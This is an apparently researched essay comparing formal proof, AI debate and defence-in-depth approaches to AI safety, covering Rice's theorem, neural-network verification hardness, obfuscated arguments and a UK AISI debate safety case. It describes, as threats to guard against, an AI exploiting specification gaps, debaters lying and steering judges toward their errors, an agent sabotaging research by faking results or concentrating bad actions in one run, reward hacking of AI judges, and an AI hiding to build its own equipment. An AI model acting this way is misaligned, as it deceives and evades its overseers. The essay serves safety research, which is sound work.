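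To stop a hostile AI from exploiting gaps in a specification, Ammann suggests requiring a second proof, that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then convey at most one bit of information, by answering or refusing to answer. With 1,024 correct answers, its choice could convey about ten bits. But most programming tasks have a vast number of correct solutions. The specification would have to allow only one, such as the shortest, and proving that no shorter program works can be extremely hard.

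Dalrymple and colleagues add that most approaches to AI safety require someone to formalise what the AI should do. This is a weaker reply to people who favour debate, because a human judge can recognise a harmful answer without a definition of harm. For a general assistant, the critics have the stronger case. Their case would weaken if someone wrote a formal definition of harmful medical advice, and an AI searching for cases where the definition disagreed with a panel of doctors found none.

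### Whether the problem has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds objects that a proof about a world model leaves the problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit". The developer must then convince him that the model matches reality closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen.

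Replacing one question with another is worthwhile if the new one is easier to answer. In the car and cyclist example, the proof replaced the question of whether an AI overtakes safely with whether cyclists ever drift faster than 0.4 metres per second, and traffic engineers can measure drift with a camera. But if a proof about a chatbot depends on a model of how millions of readers will react to its answers, checking that model is harder than answering the original question. Threat modelling has the same weakness because it also relies on beliefs about the world.

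One of Omohundro's own examples shows how a model can leave out the cause of a disaster. In 2024, a container ship lost power and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. Omohundro thinks that provably trustworthy records of a ship's parts and maintenance would help prevent such accidents. But a proof based on the ship's circuit diagram could easily have missed the danger, because the power sources in a circuit diagram don't fail. Someone would have had to think of adding power failure to the model and estimate how likely it was.

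He also wants AIs that design bridges to prove they followed the engineers' rules. Those rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could look for a fault that the rules don't cover, and the proof would still be valid.

Dickson raises a more practical difficulty. Even if a DNA synthesizer comes with a valid proof, its buyer still has to establish that the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes, with the same circuits and no hidden back door. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine running it at all. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie each certificate to a particular system. A signature can show who issued a certificate and that nobody has altered it since, but she acknowledges that the user must still trust the hardware.

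So the problem does move, but for some tasks it moves to where people can deal with it. Researchers could measure how much this helps by planting the same false assumptions in a formal world model and an ordinary threat model, then checking in which one reviewers find more of them.

### Too late or too expensive

Dickson expects AI to get better at proving theorems but thinks the hard part is building the models and specifications. Experts have spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping without producing the models that these proofs would need. He argues that an AI at the level of a human expert would just add to those hours, and that only a superintelligence would make a decisive difference, by which time it would be too late.

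But expert hours could become abundant. A hundred thousand copies of such an AI, working around the clock, would put in ten million hours in just over four days. This could greatly speed up work that is mostly thinking, such as turning existing science into formal models. It would help much less where data are missing, because a five-year study of a disease would still take five years. Dickson's argument is therefore stronger for biology than for software.

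Ammann expects AI assistants to draft world models for experts to check. As evidence of progress, she pointed to miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, where the success rate had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. In 2024, Omohundro relayed a forecast that AI would prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD by 2026. AI has since gone well beyond that level. Proofs are now much easier to find, but this doesn't resolve Dickson's point about models.

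Dickson also argues that a proof that a drone can't crash would be worth a lot of money, so we would already have examples if such proofs were practical. Omohundro has a good explanation for why companies rarely use formal methods: testing is good enough for most software. Chip makers, who can't easily repair a chip they have sold, use formal methods more, but they still verify only parts of a chip and test the whole by simulation. In 2023, one team reported that verifying a circuit for double-precision division took seven and a half hours of computing. A company has to do this only once for each design, but a whole processor is far more complicated.

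Companies would also have to consider what they gave up. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doubts that it can match machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also thinks that restricting AI to a tool that only answers questions is unstable, because a user could ask it for the best next action, have a robot carry it out, and repeat. To prevent this, Omohundro relies on hardware that requires proofs. Such hardware wouldn't stop an AI that went into hiding and built its own equipment, a problem he calls "potentially huge".

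A participant in the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but about current and near-future AI when arguing that it is important. This seems fair, because the advocates' timetable is plausible for software but much less so for biology or human behaviour. The most useful figure would be the share of AI's economically valuable work that could go through a proof check without becoming much slower or worse.

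### What Rice's theorem rules out

Other critics argue that mathematics itself rules out proofs of safety. They cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s. It concerns behavioural properties, which depend only on what a program computes and not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can always determine correctly, in finite time, whether an arbitrary program has it. "Never outputs the recipe for a nerve agent" is one such property.

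To see why, suppose that someone had an algorithm that could decide this for every program. Take any program A and any input *x*, and write a new program T that does the following:

1. Run A on *x* and ignore the result.
2. Output the recipe.

T is unsafe if A eventually stops, and safe if A runs forever, because then T never reaches the second step. Applying the safety algorithm to T would therefore show whether A stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program and input, so the safety algorithm can't exist.

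The theorem rules out a single algorithm that gives the right answer for every program. People can still prove things about particular programs. For example, it is trivial to prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops never outputs the recipe. The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that accepts only programs that come with a valid proof of safety. This checker would never accept an unsafe program, but it would sometimes be too cautious. It would reject T if nobody could prove that A runs forever, even if T was safe.

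Developers can also write programs that are easy to prove things about. If T had to shut down whenever A took more than a million steps, anyone could find out whether T was safe by running it in isolation. Omohundro gives essentially this reply to the undecidability argument, that people don't need to verify arbitrary software because they can design systems to be verifiable.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They start with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, which produces an unlimited number of systems with that property. In one of their designs, a function checks each output of a neural network and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. The combined system always satisfies this function,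 whatever the network does, as long as both finish running. They admit that defining the function is the main difficulty, so they still have to specify what counts as harm.

The difficulty might seem to return when an AI rewrites itself. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses Rice's theorem to show that, for a broad class of rewriting rules, no algorithm can always tell whether a program's next rewrite will keep it safe. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. He thinks the same obstacle applies when one AI supervises another, as in debate.

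That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose that programs output whole numbers and that each rewrite of a program adds 1 to its output. Call a program safe if its output isn't 0. A program that outputs −1 is safe, but its next version won't be. No algorithm can work out the output of every program, so none can always tell whether the next rewrite preserves safety. But if a program starts by outputting 1, its later versions will output 2, 3, 4 and so on. Its output changes with every rewrite, yet it is easy to prove that it stays safe.

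Gumbau Mezquita would say that an AI that adopts only provably safe rewrites has given up some of its generality. I agree, but its developers might gladly accept that loss. He also grants that a single fixed, finite system can be certified in principle, though perhaps only with an impossible amount of resources.

### The cost of verifying a neural network

For neural networks, the computing time verification takes is a much more serious obstacle than undecidability. Many networks use ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged (on) and turn negative numbers into zero (off). *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that if no unit turned negative numbers into zero, verification would reduce to linear programming, which computers can do quickly. It also reduces to linear programming once a verifier has fixed which units are on and which are off. But 100 units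 can have up to 2^100, or about 10^30, on-off patterns. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

Better algorithms can skip most of the patterns in many cases, but probably not in every case. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) recounts that the developers of a verifier called Reluplex showed the problem to be NP-complete. A computer can quickly check whether a given input makes the network break a rule. But an algorithm that could quickly find such an input whenever one existed would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

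The problem stays hard even when the network's shape is restricted. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves a similar hardness result for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that the problem is still NP-complete for networks only four units wide. Allowing a small error doesn't help either, according to results collected in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023).

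Hatfield-Dodds points out that proofs often treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, which can make their conclusions irrelevant to the real network. For some specifications, verifying networks with realistic low-precision arithmetic is even harder, because the problem is PSPACE-hard, which researchers believe makes it harder than any problem in NP.

This also limits what a fast proof checker can do. One bad input is enough to show that a network is unsafe. But if NP and coNP differ, as is widely conjectured in complexity theory, some safe networks have no proof of safety that is short relative to the size of the network, and even a fast checker is little help when the proof is extremely long.

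These results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. Verifiers can also save time by giving up exactness. Suppose that two units both compute ReLU(*x*) for an input *x* between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other, so the output is always 0. A fast verifier that tracks only the range of each unit can show only that the output is at most 1, so it can't prove that the output stays at or below 0.5. If it splits the input range at 0.5 and treats each half separately, its upper bound falls to 0.5 and the proof succeeds. But splitting the range of each of 100 inputs in two would create 2^100 cases.

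Researchers continue to improve these tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on eight teams that competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. But Hatfield-Dodds says that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal verification to be useful. Omohundro agrees that verification is unlikely to be practical for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and Ammann largely agrees about large models. Gagandeep Singh is more optimistic about verifying the largest models.

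Omohundro and Ammann therefore want to leave the network unverified and have a gatekeeper check a proof of each answer. This avoids the hardness results for neural networks, because the proof is about the answer. It also limits the AI to answers that someone can specify and prove things about, such as a program or a flight path. Nobody knows how to do that for medical advice, or for an opinion on which experiment to run next.

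## The view that debate can stand in for proof

Supporters of debate start from questions that nobody knows how to write a specification for. A person may be unable to answer such a question, or even check a long answer, but may still be able to tell which of two AIs is right about one small point. Resolution, a research organisation that Geoffrey Irving and others launched in 2026, writes that the ideal would be a proof of safety before anyone builds superintelligence, but that "we probably have to settle well short of this ideal". Like UK AISI's debate team, it therefore wants theorems about what debate training achieves, under assumptions about how the training goes.

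### The game and the training

*AI safety via debate*, by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, describes a game in which two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge then picks a winner, and one debater's gain is the other's loss.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters never list everything that matters about the two places. They follow a single line of argument until neither can add anything that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has admitted that Bali beat Alaska. Neither debater has to lie, since both may give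 the same answer.

Developers would train the debaters by self-play. Two copies of one model debate each other many times, and training reinforces whatever wins. AlphaZero learned Go this way. A beginner can't tell whether one of its moves is good, but can watch two copies play the game to the end and count the score. People don't have time to judge millions of debates, so a second model would learn to predict their verdicts and judge most of the debates. After training, the developers could ask the model for an answer without running a debate.

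The view that debate can stand in for proof rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, telling the truth is the best strategy for debaters, and they might learn it through self-play.

### The sum of 1,024 numbers

Suppose a judge wants to know the sum of 1,024 numbers but has time to look at only one of them. The true total is 5,120. Alice claims it is 5,121, and Bob objects.

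Alice must now state the totals of the first 512 numbers and the last 512, and her two figures must add up to 5,121. The true totals are 2,570 and 2,550, so at least one of hers must be wrong. Say she gives 2,570 and 2,551. Bob disputes the second, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. The disputed part halves each round, so after ten rounds only one number is left. Alice claims it is, say, 6. The judge looks at it and sees a 5, so Bob wins.

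If Alice had given the true total, she could have given true figures for every half, and the last number would have matched whichever halves Bob chose. If her opponent can add, she can win only by telling the truth. The judge does ten additions and looks at one number. With a million numbers, the debate would take 20 rounds. *AI safety via debate* uses the same method to count the prime numbers in a huge range, with the judge testing one number at the end.

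Looking at one number is good evidence only because Bob chose it. A judge who picked at random would miss Alice's false number 1,023 times out of 1,024. The method therefore depends on Bob knowing, at every split, which half is wrong.

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues work out how little a judge needs to read. In one of their protocols, Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to a step that doesn't follow. If the computation is a circuit with *s* logic gates, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits to find the gate Bob means, then three more for its output and its two inputs. For a million gates, the total is about 23 bits. But the protocol assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds a mistake if there is one.

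### Which questions a debate can settle

Computer scientists usually call a procedure fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a fast procedure can check. For example, solving a large Sudoku may be hard, but anyone can quickly check a completed grid. A fast judge who checks one AI's answers directly can settle questions in NP.

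PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limit on the number of moves. To show that the answer is "yes", an AI would have to cover every reply the opponent could make at every turn. With ten legal moves at each turn and 100 turns, there are 10^100 possible games. But two perfect players could settle the question by playing one game in front of somebody who knows the rules. The main theorem of *AI safety via debate* generalises this to any question in PSPACE. With a suitable polynomial-time judge, optimal play in a debate gives the right answer. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much more.

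In "AI Safety via Debate," Irving, Christiano and Amodei show that a judge limited to polynomial time can correctly answer any question in PSPACE by judging a debate between perfect players. Those players may need to do calculations that would take any real computer longer than the age of the universe. Irving, Christiano and Amodei call the result an analogy and don't expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They take it to mean that a weak judge need not be what limits a strong AI.

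A result from around 1990 shows that a judge can settle the same class of questions by questioning a single untrusted AI as by judging a debate between two. But the single-AI method needs a complete mathematical description of the computation, which doesn't exist if part of the computation is "ask a person whether this clause is fair". The judge can only put the question to the person and get an answer, which computer scientists call black-box access. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) cite a proof that no single-AI method works for every computation of this kind. If the result depends on thousands of human judgements all being right, a judge with a single AI must check every one, whereas in a debate the opponent picks the one to check.

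Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two AIs of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. They show that a single AI is enough if the result is robust, meaning it would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements were wrong. If the result can tolerate errors in 1% of the judgements, an AI would have to falsify more than 1% to change it, and 300 random checks would catch at least one false judgement with about 95% probability. The full method is more complicated because later questions can depend on earlier answers. It needs no second debater, but it works only for questions where no small set of judgements decides the outcome.

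### Debaters with limited computing power

An honest AI with limited computing power might lose a debate because defending the truth takes too long. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The judge needs much less time and consults people only a fixed number of times.

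Their main example is an AI that drafts long contracts. Every passage matters, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, but lawyers can't read every draft the AI produces in training. Instead, Alice writes out her reasoning for the whole contract, Bob picks one step, and a lawyer judges only that step. The amount the lawyer has to judge doesn't grow with the length of the contract.

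The 2023 protocols also fix a weakness in how debate handles chance. Suppose a debate concerns a simulation of 100 coin tosses, and Alice reports 100 heads. Bob can't point to a false step, because heads is a plausible result for any single toss. But the chance of the whole sequence is about 1 in 10^30. Human judgement is also partly random, since the same lawyer may give different answers on different days. The new protocols can handle this randomness under suitable assumptions. The main theorem has a proof that Lean can check, which makes a mistake in the proof very unlikely, but Lean can't check whether real lawyers behave like the theorem's random black box.

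The main drawback is that Alice must write out her complete argument in a form people can follow. For a software patch, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the version for people may be far too long for an AI to produce, even if the AI's own reasoning is short. If the length grew as the cube of the AI's reasoning, 1,000 steps would become a billion. The halving game avoids this because Alice spells out only the part that Bob disputes, but it also gives a liar a new way to win.

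### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how they found the problem in 2020 by having people debate physics questions. They wanted judges who could reason well but didn't know the physics, so they accepted people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

The dishonest debaters used many tricks, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. To prevent debaters from evading questions, they required them to state explicit claims and pursue one objection at a time. Debaters also used ambiguous words and settled on a meaning later, so Barnes and Christiano let their opponents cross-examine them. With AIs, the opponent would question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. With people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate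 could answer instead.

An *obfuscated argument* is a long argument for a false conclusion in which both debaters know there must be a mistake, but neither can find it. Barnes and Christiano found no rule that stopped these arguments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they studied.

They also give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a claim F that both debaters know is false. She picks a statement G that is about 50% likely to be true and that neither debater can settle. She then argues that:

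1. G is true.
2. If G is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if G is false and the second if G is true. Bob knows that Alice has made a mistake but can't tell where. Alice can split both claims again in the same way, which gives four claims, only one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 possible end points and one false claim among them, as in the dispute about the sum. But this time Bob has to guess at every split, so his chance of reaching the false claim is 1 in 1,024.

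For example, a computer can quickly show that a very large number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. To show which range she is wrong about, Bob would have to find a factor, and there is no known fast way to do that for large numbers.

Bob could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find, so his failure to find one means little. Barnes and Christiano therefore don't think this example would cause trouble in practice. The physics arguments were harder to deal with because they looked like honest ones. An honest argument may also have hundreds of steps that all need to be right, and a dishonest opponent can say that one of them must be wrong without saying which. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, but so is almost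 every step in a dishonest one. The judge would believe lies by accepting both kinds of argument and lose many true conclusions by rejecting both.

This greatly reduces what debate can guarantee. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could guide a judge through arguments far too long for anyone to write down. They now think that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only answers to questions in the complexity class MA. For these questions, a debater could write out the entire argument and a fast checker, which may use random numbers, could verify it. They add that an expert is often justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to give a layperson a step-by-step argument for it. The expert's confidence may come from having seen many similar cases.

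### Putting a probability on every claim

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a game in which Bob doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each combination of them is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim for further debate and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains the size of his error if she is right and loses it if she is wrong. The debate continues this way until it reaches a subclaim that a person can judge.

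Suppose Alice gives ten subclaims that must all be true, and both debaters know that exactly one is false, but not which. Bob says just that, so he gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the main claim no chance at all. Alice picks a subclaim at random, says that 90% is too low, and a person judges it. Nine times out of ten it is true, and she gains 0.1. The tenth time it is false, and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

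(0.9 × 0.1) − (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.

Alice no longer gains from obfuscation. More generally, the paper proves that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward for dishonesty close to zero. The amount of computing Bob needs depends on how much Alice uses. In a code review, Bob could doubt a tangled program without finding the bug, and Alice would need to supply enough tests to overcome his doubts.

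Bob can also use the same trick against the truth. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it. Bob again says that exactly one is false. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on each subclaim, so Alice gains little by correcting him. To ensure that honesty is rewarded, the theorem assumes that Alice has a *stable* argument, in which small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. The number *ρ* measures this. If each subclaim has a chance of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion's chance of being wrong is at most *ρ* × *ε*. For ten subclaims that must all be true, *ρ* is 10.

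Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most published studies find a drug works, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to make the claim false, so *ρ* is 4 whether there are 30 studies or 3,000. An argument that combines many pieces of evidence can therefore be stable, but a long chain of deductions usually isn't. The single-AI method of Chen and colleagues excludes fragile arguments for a similar reason.

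Stability also affects how much computing Bob may need. If Alice is honest and the debate has *d* levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees her an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1). With three levels, this is 1/256 if *ρ* is 4 and 1/10,000 if *ρ* is 10. Bob has to keep a dishonest Alice's reward below that level, and the theorem's upper bound on the computing he needs grows with the inverse square of that level. This multiplies the bound by about 65,000 in the first case and 100 million in the second. The bound also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. Bob might manage with much less computing, but nobody has proved that he can.

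Alice must also know the right answer to every subclaim she uses. If she doesn't, or if her argument is unstable, the protocol tends to reject what she says, even when it is true. Rejecting a true answer is harmless but unhelpful, like the car staying behind a cyclist because the verifier can't show that overtaking is safe.

The first version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who are now among its authors found and corrected the mistake. Proofs about debate can be wrong like any others, and this one had not been checked in Lean, unlike the main theorem of 2023.

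### Where the theorems stop

The theorems about debate show that honesty wins if the debaters play as well as possible, the judge is reliable and the question divides up in the right way. Developers who use debate are making an empirical bet that real training, judges and questions come close enough to these conditions.

*AI safety via debate* already described how training could go wrong. Both debaters might learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. One could then start lying again and win for a while. In other games, developers have sometimes prevented such cycles by having a model play against its earlier versions, but this doesn't always work. Resolution says that debate is useless if practical training can't reach its safe strategies, even if they exist, and it doesn't aim to prove that neural networks will reach them.

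Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a small language model to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages, with larger models judging the final claims. The debaters learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play, and didn't become more truthful. Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory don't reliably produce the intended behaviour in training, and that the models' small size doesn't fully explain the failure. But the trained models had only about a billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so it is hard to tell how a capable model would do. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) is more encouraging, since debate training on maths problems made the models less prone to gaming an AI judge than ordinary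 training did.

A judge who rarely makes mistakes could still decide every debate wrongly, because debaters can steer towards the mistakes. Suppose the judge would read 99.9% of the 1,024 numbers correctly, all except a single 1 that looks like a 7. Alice claims a total that is 6 too high, and at every split she puts the extra 6 in the half that contains this number. Bob can find a false claim only by following her there, and at the end the judge reads a 7 and declares Alice the winner.

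More judges help if their errors are independent. If three judges each make a mistake 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if the 1 looks like a 7 to every judge, they all make the same mistake and voting doesn't help. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* mentions a finding by Konstantinos Voudouris of UK AISI that debate can backfire when debaters exploit such systematic biases. Irving, Christiano and Amodei worried in particular that people judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They suggested selecting better judges, training them, and finding out which questions people can't judge reliably.

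Many questions also don't split into parts that a person could check. An experienced scientist may have a good sense of which experiment to run next but be unable to break that judgment into simple claims. Barnes and Christiano think debate is suited to knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning, and much less to knowledge from seeing patterns in data. This matters because neural networks learn mainly from patterns. A debate-trained AI might still answer questions that can't be split up well, but the theorems give no reason to expect it.

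### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which researchers at UK AISI published in 2025, shows what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate. It describes a hypothetical AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for AI research. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and does work that would take a person one or two weeks. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

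The argument has four main claims, and each needs a mixture of theory and observation:

| Claim | What a proof or calculation could show | What experiments or observation could show | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent is good at the debate game | Near-optimal debaters exist that don't need unrealistic computing power | Further training brings little improvement | Whether training has found the best strategies or got stuck on worse ones |
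| Skill at the game implies honesty | Debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument | Judges make few systematic errors in trial debates | Whether small errors can change the final answer |
| Honesty lasts through deployment | Continued training limits the total harm from errors, if the first two claims hold | The company updates every copy of the agent often enough | What happens if a few errors before the next update can do great harm |
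| The setting tolerates some errors | The agent is unlikely to take enough bad actions to succeed | Experts who look for ways to sabotage the work find none that needs only a few bad actions | Subtle or coordinated sabotage |

The first claim assumes that the agent explored enough strategies in training that it isn't missing a much better one. Without this assumption, a developer who saw the scores level off couldn't tell whether the agent had mastered the game. The sketch calls the lack of a reliable way to establish that exploration was sufficient a major gap. It also leaves the evidence for one part of the claim blank, saying the authors have mostly a hunch that poor exploration is the main thing that could go wrong.

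The argument for the second claim is indirect because people can't check superhuman answers themselves. The sketch starts from a hypothetical debate that covers every argument and counterargument, with a simulated human judge assessing each line. Nobody could run this exhaustive debate, but mathematicians could prove that an ordinary debate gives nearly the same answers. That proof wouldn't show that the answers are true. A debater might use a word in different senses in different branches of the argument, and a judge who saw only the end of one branch wouldn't notice. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. Developers could test the judges with debates on mathematical questions with known answers, but people who judge mathematics well might still misjudge research plans.

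To support the third claim, the company would keep using debate to check the agent's answers and actions after deployment, and would retrain the agent regularly. If the agent started to behave differently, it would face the same pressure towards honesty as before. This argument is simple, and the evidence for it would mostly be about whether the company had set up the process properly.

The fourth claim is a matter of arithmetic once someone has estimated the inputs. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent takes 200 actions in each run, 1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires at least ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about 1 in 25,000. But an agent could behave perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth. Its error rate would still be 1%, but the chance of sabotage in any given run would now be 1% too, about 250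 times higher than before. The sketch proposes resetting the data centre between runs and retraining the agent while it works, which are meant to make coordination harder. It also proposes debating the final paper many times and using it only if it passes every time.

According to the paper, the whole argument "is not strong with current techniques", even for the low-stakes settings it covers. If a single action could cause a catastrophe, the fourth claim would be false by definition, and retraining would come too late to support the third. For such settings, the paper suggests having the agent propose many actions and checking them by debate before it carries one out, but expresses little confidence that this would be enough.

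## The view that proof and empirical methods belong together

The safety case for debate combines theorems with experiments because neither could support the whole argument alone. Many researchers think developers should use both in AI safety generally. Developers would keep testing after somebody finds a proof, and they wouldn't wait for a proof before relying on other safeguards.

Engineers call this idea *defence in depth*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes it as independent layers of safeguards, so that if one layer fails, others can still prevent harm. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing together greatly reduce infections, though none always works. Similarly, an AI company might combine a model trained to refuse dangerous requests with filters on its inputs and outputs. Some safeguards don't involve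 the model at all, such as controls on the materials needed for a biological attack.

Proof is rarely one of these layers today. Bengio, Clare and colleagues find that nearly all leading developers train their models to withstand known attacks, while formal verification has "seen little use to date in production systems". They note that proofs are hard to scale up to large models and assume that conditions in use match those in testing, and that researchers haven't tried them against many types of adversary.

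*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) also adopts defence in depth. This research agenda came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Tegmark helped to write it, although he wants proofs for powerful AI. It covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. It describes formal verification as "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but says that current methods can't give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

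The best reason to combine proofs and tests is that they miss different faults. A proof about the patched image program's source code covers every file but assumes that the compiler and chip work correctly. A fuzzer runs the compiled program on a real chip, so it can expose a compiler fault, but only if one of its files triggers the fault. If the company uses both, an attacker needs a fault that the proof doesn't cover and the fuzzer missed.

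### Safety cases with several kinds of evidence

A traditional safety case for an aircraft control system divides the claim that the system is safe into smaller claims about its parts, and supports each with analysis, tests or proofs. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* explains why this is hard for AI. Developers discover what a model can do only after training it. There is often no agreed right answer to test against, so they can show only that the system is no worse than what people used before. A company that builds on another firm's model may not control when that model changes. The paper therefore allows a single safety case to combine deduction with statistics, comparison and expert judgement.

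For the AI coding agent, a proof could show that each patch obeys the rule about memory. The 3,000 clean trials could support the claim that at most 0.1% of the agent's patches are bad, and a comparison could show that the company's own programmers do no better. If the supplier then replaced the underlying model, the trials and the comparison would provide little evidence about the new one. The proofs would be unaffected, because the checker examines each new patch regardless of which model wrote it.

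Deduction also needs support from observation. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Assurance 2.0, which requires a valid argument, evidence that ties the argument to fact, and simplifications that are "true enough" for the decision. The rule that cyclists never drift sideways faster than 0.4 metres per second is one such simplification. It is strictly false, because a cyclist who falls off may move faster. We can deduce what follows from the rule, but we have to observe cyclists to find out whether it is true enough.

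### Proving some parts and testing the rest

One way to combine the methods is to prove things about the small parts on which safety depends and test the parts that a machine has learned. Song and colleagues give the example of a physicist, who can usually write a program for a rocket-steering method they have discovered but not for the method they use to recognise their mother. Engineers can specify and verify the steering program, but they have to test a face recogniser.

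*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan for the British programme she directs, cites HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. HACMS engineers put formally verified components into real systems, including a crewed helicopter. One of these components was seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Red teams then attacked the systems at length, and the verified components held up. The attacks were useful despite the proofs because they tested the components on real machines and not just in a mathematical model.

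Testing one part of a system can also support an assumption that a proof about the whole system needs. Suppose the proof that a drone stays behind a fence assumes that the drone always knows its distance from the fence to within 1 metre. A neural network estimates this distance from camera images, and nobody can prove that it is accurate. A company makes 3,000 flights in randomly chosen ordinary conditions and checks the estimates with surveying equipment. If the error never exceeds 1 metre in these tests, the company can be 95% confident that it would exceed 1 metre on at most 0.1% of such flights. If the proof's other assumptions hold, the company can be equally confident that the drone would cross the fence on at most 0.1% of such flights.

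This conclusion is no stronger than the test, and it doesn't cover someone who paints a picture on the fence to fool the camera. But measuring a distance is much easier than judging whether a drone flies safely, and the test flights never need to put anyone at risk.

Proofs can sometimes extend to the learned parts too. Suppose a neural network controls a machine whose temperature is *x* degrees from its target, and each step at least halves that difference. Then *x*² falls to at most a quarter of its value at every step, so the temperature approaches the target from any starting point. Engineers call *x*² a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target and keeps falling everywhere else. For a power grid with thousands of variables, nobody could write down such a function by hand. Ammann wants to train neural networks to find them and have a small, trusted program check the result.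 A failed check would produce a counterexample for the next round of training. Checking takes much less computation than searching, but it still means proving something about a neural network, which can take a huge amount of computation in the worst case.

### Checking what the proof takes for granted

A proof checker cannot establish whether a specification states what people want. Song and colleagues distinguish *verification*, checking whether engineers built the system right, from *validation*, checking whether they built the right system. They suggest that red teams should attack specifications as well as finished systems.

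For the image program, a red team would look for a program that provably meets the specification but nobody would want, such as the one that copies every picture to a public folder. The company would then add a third clause about where pictures may go, and the red team would try again.

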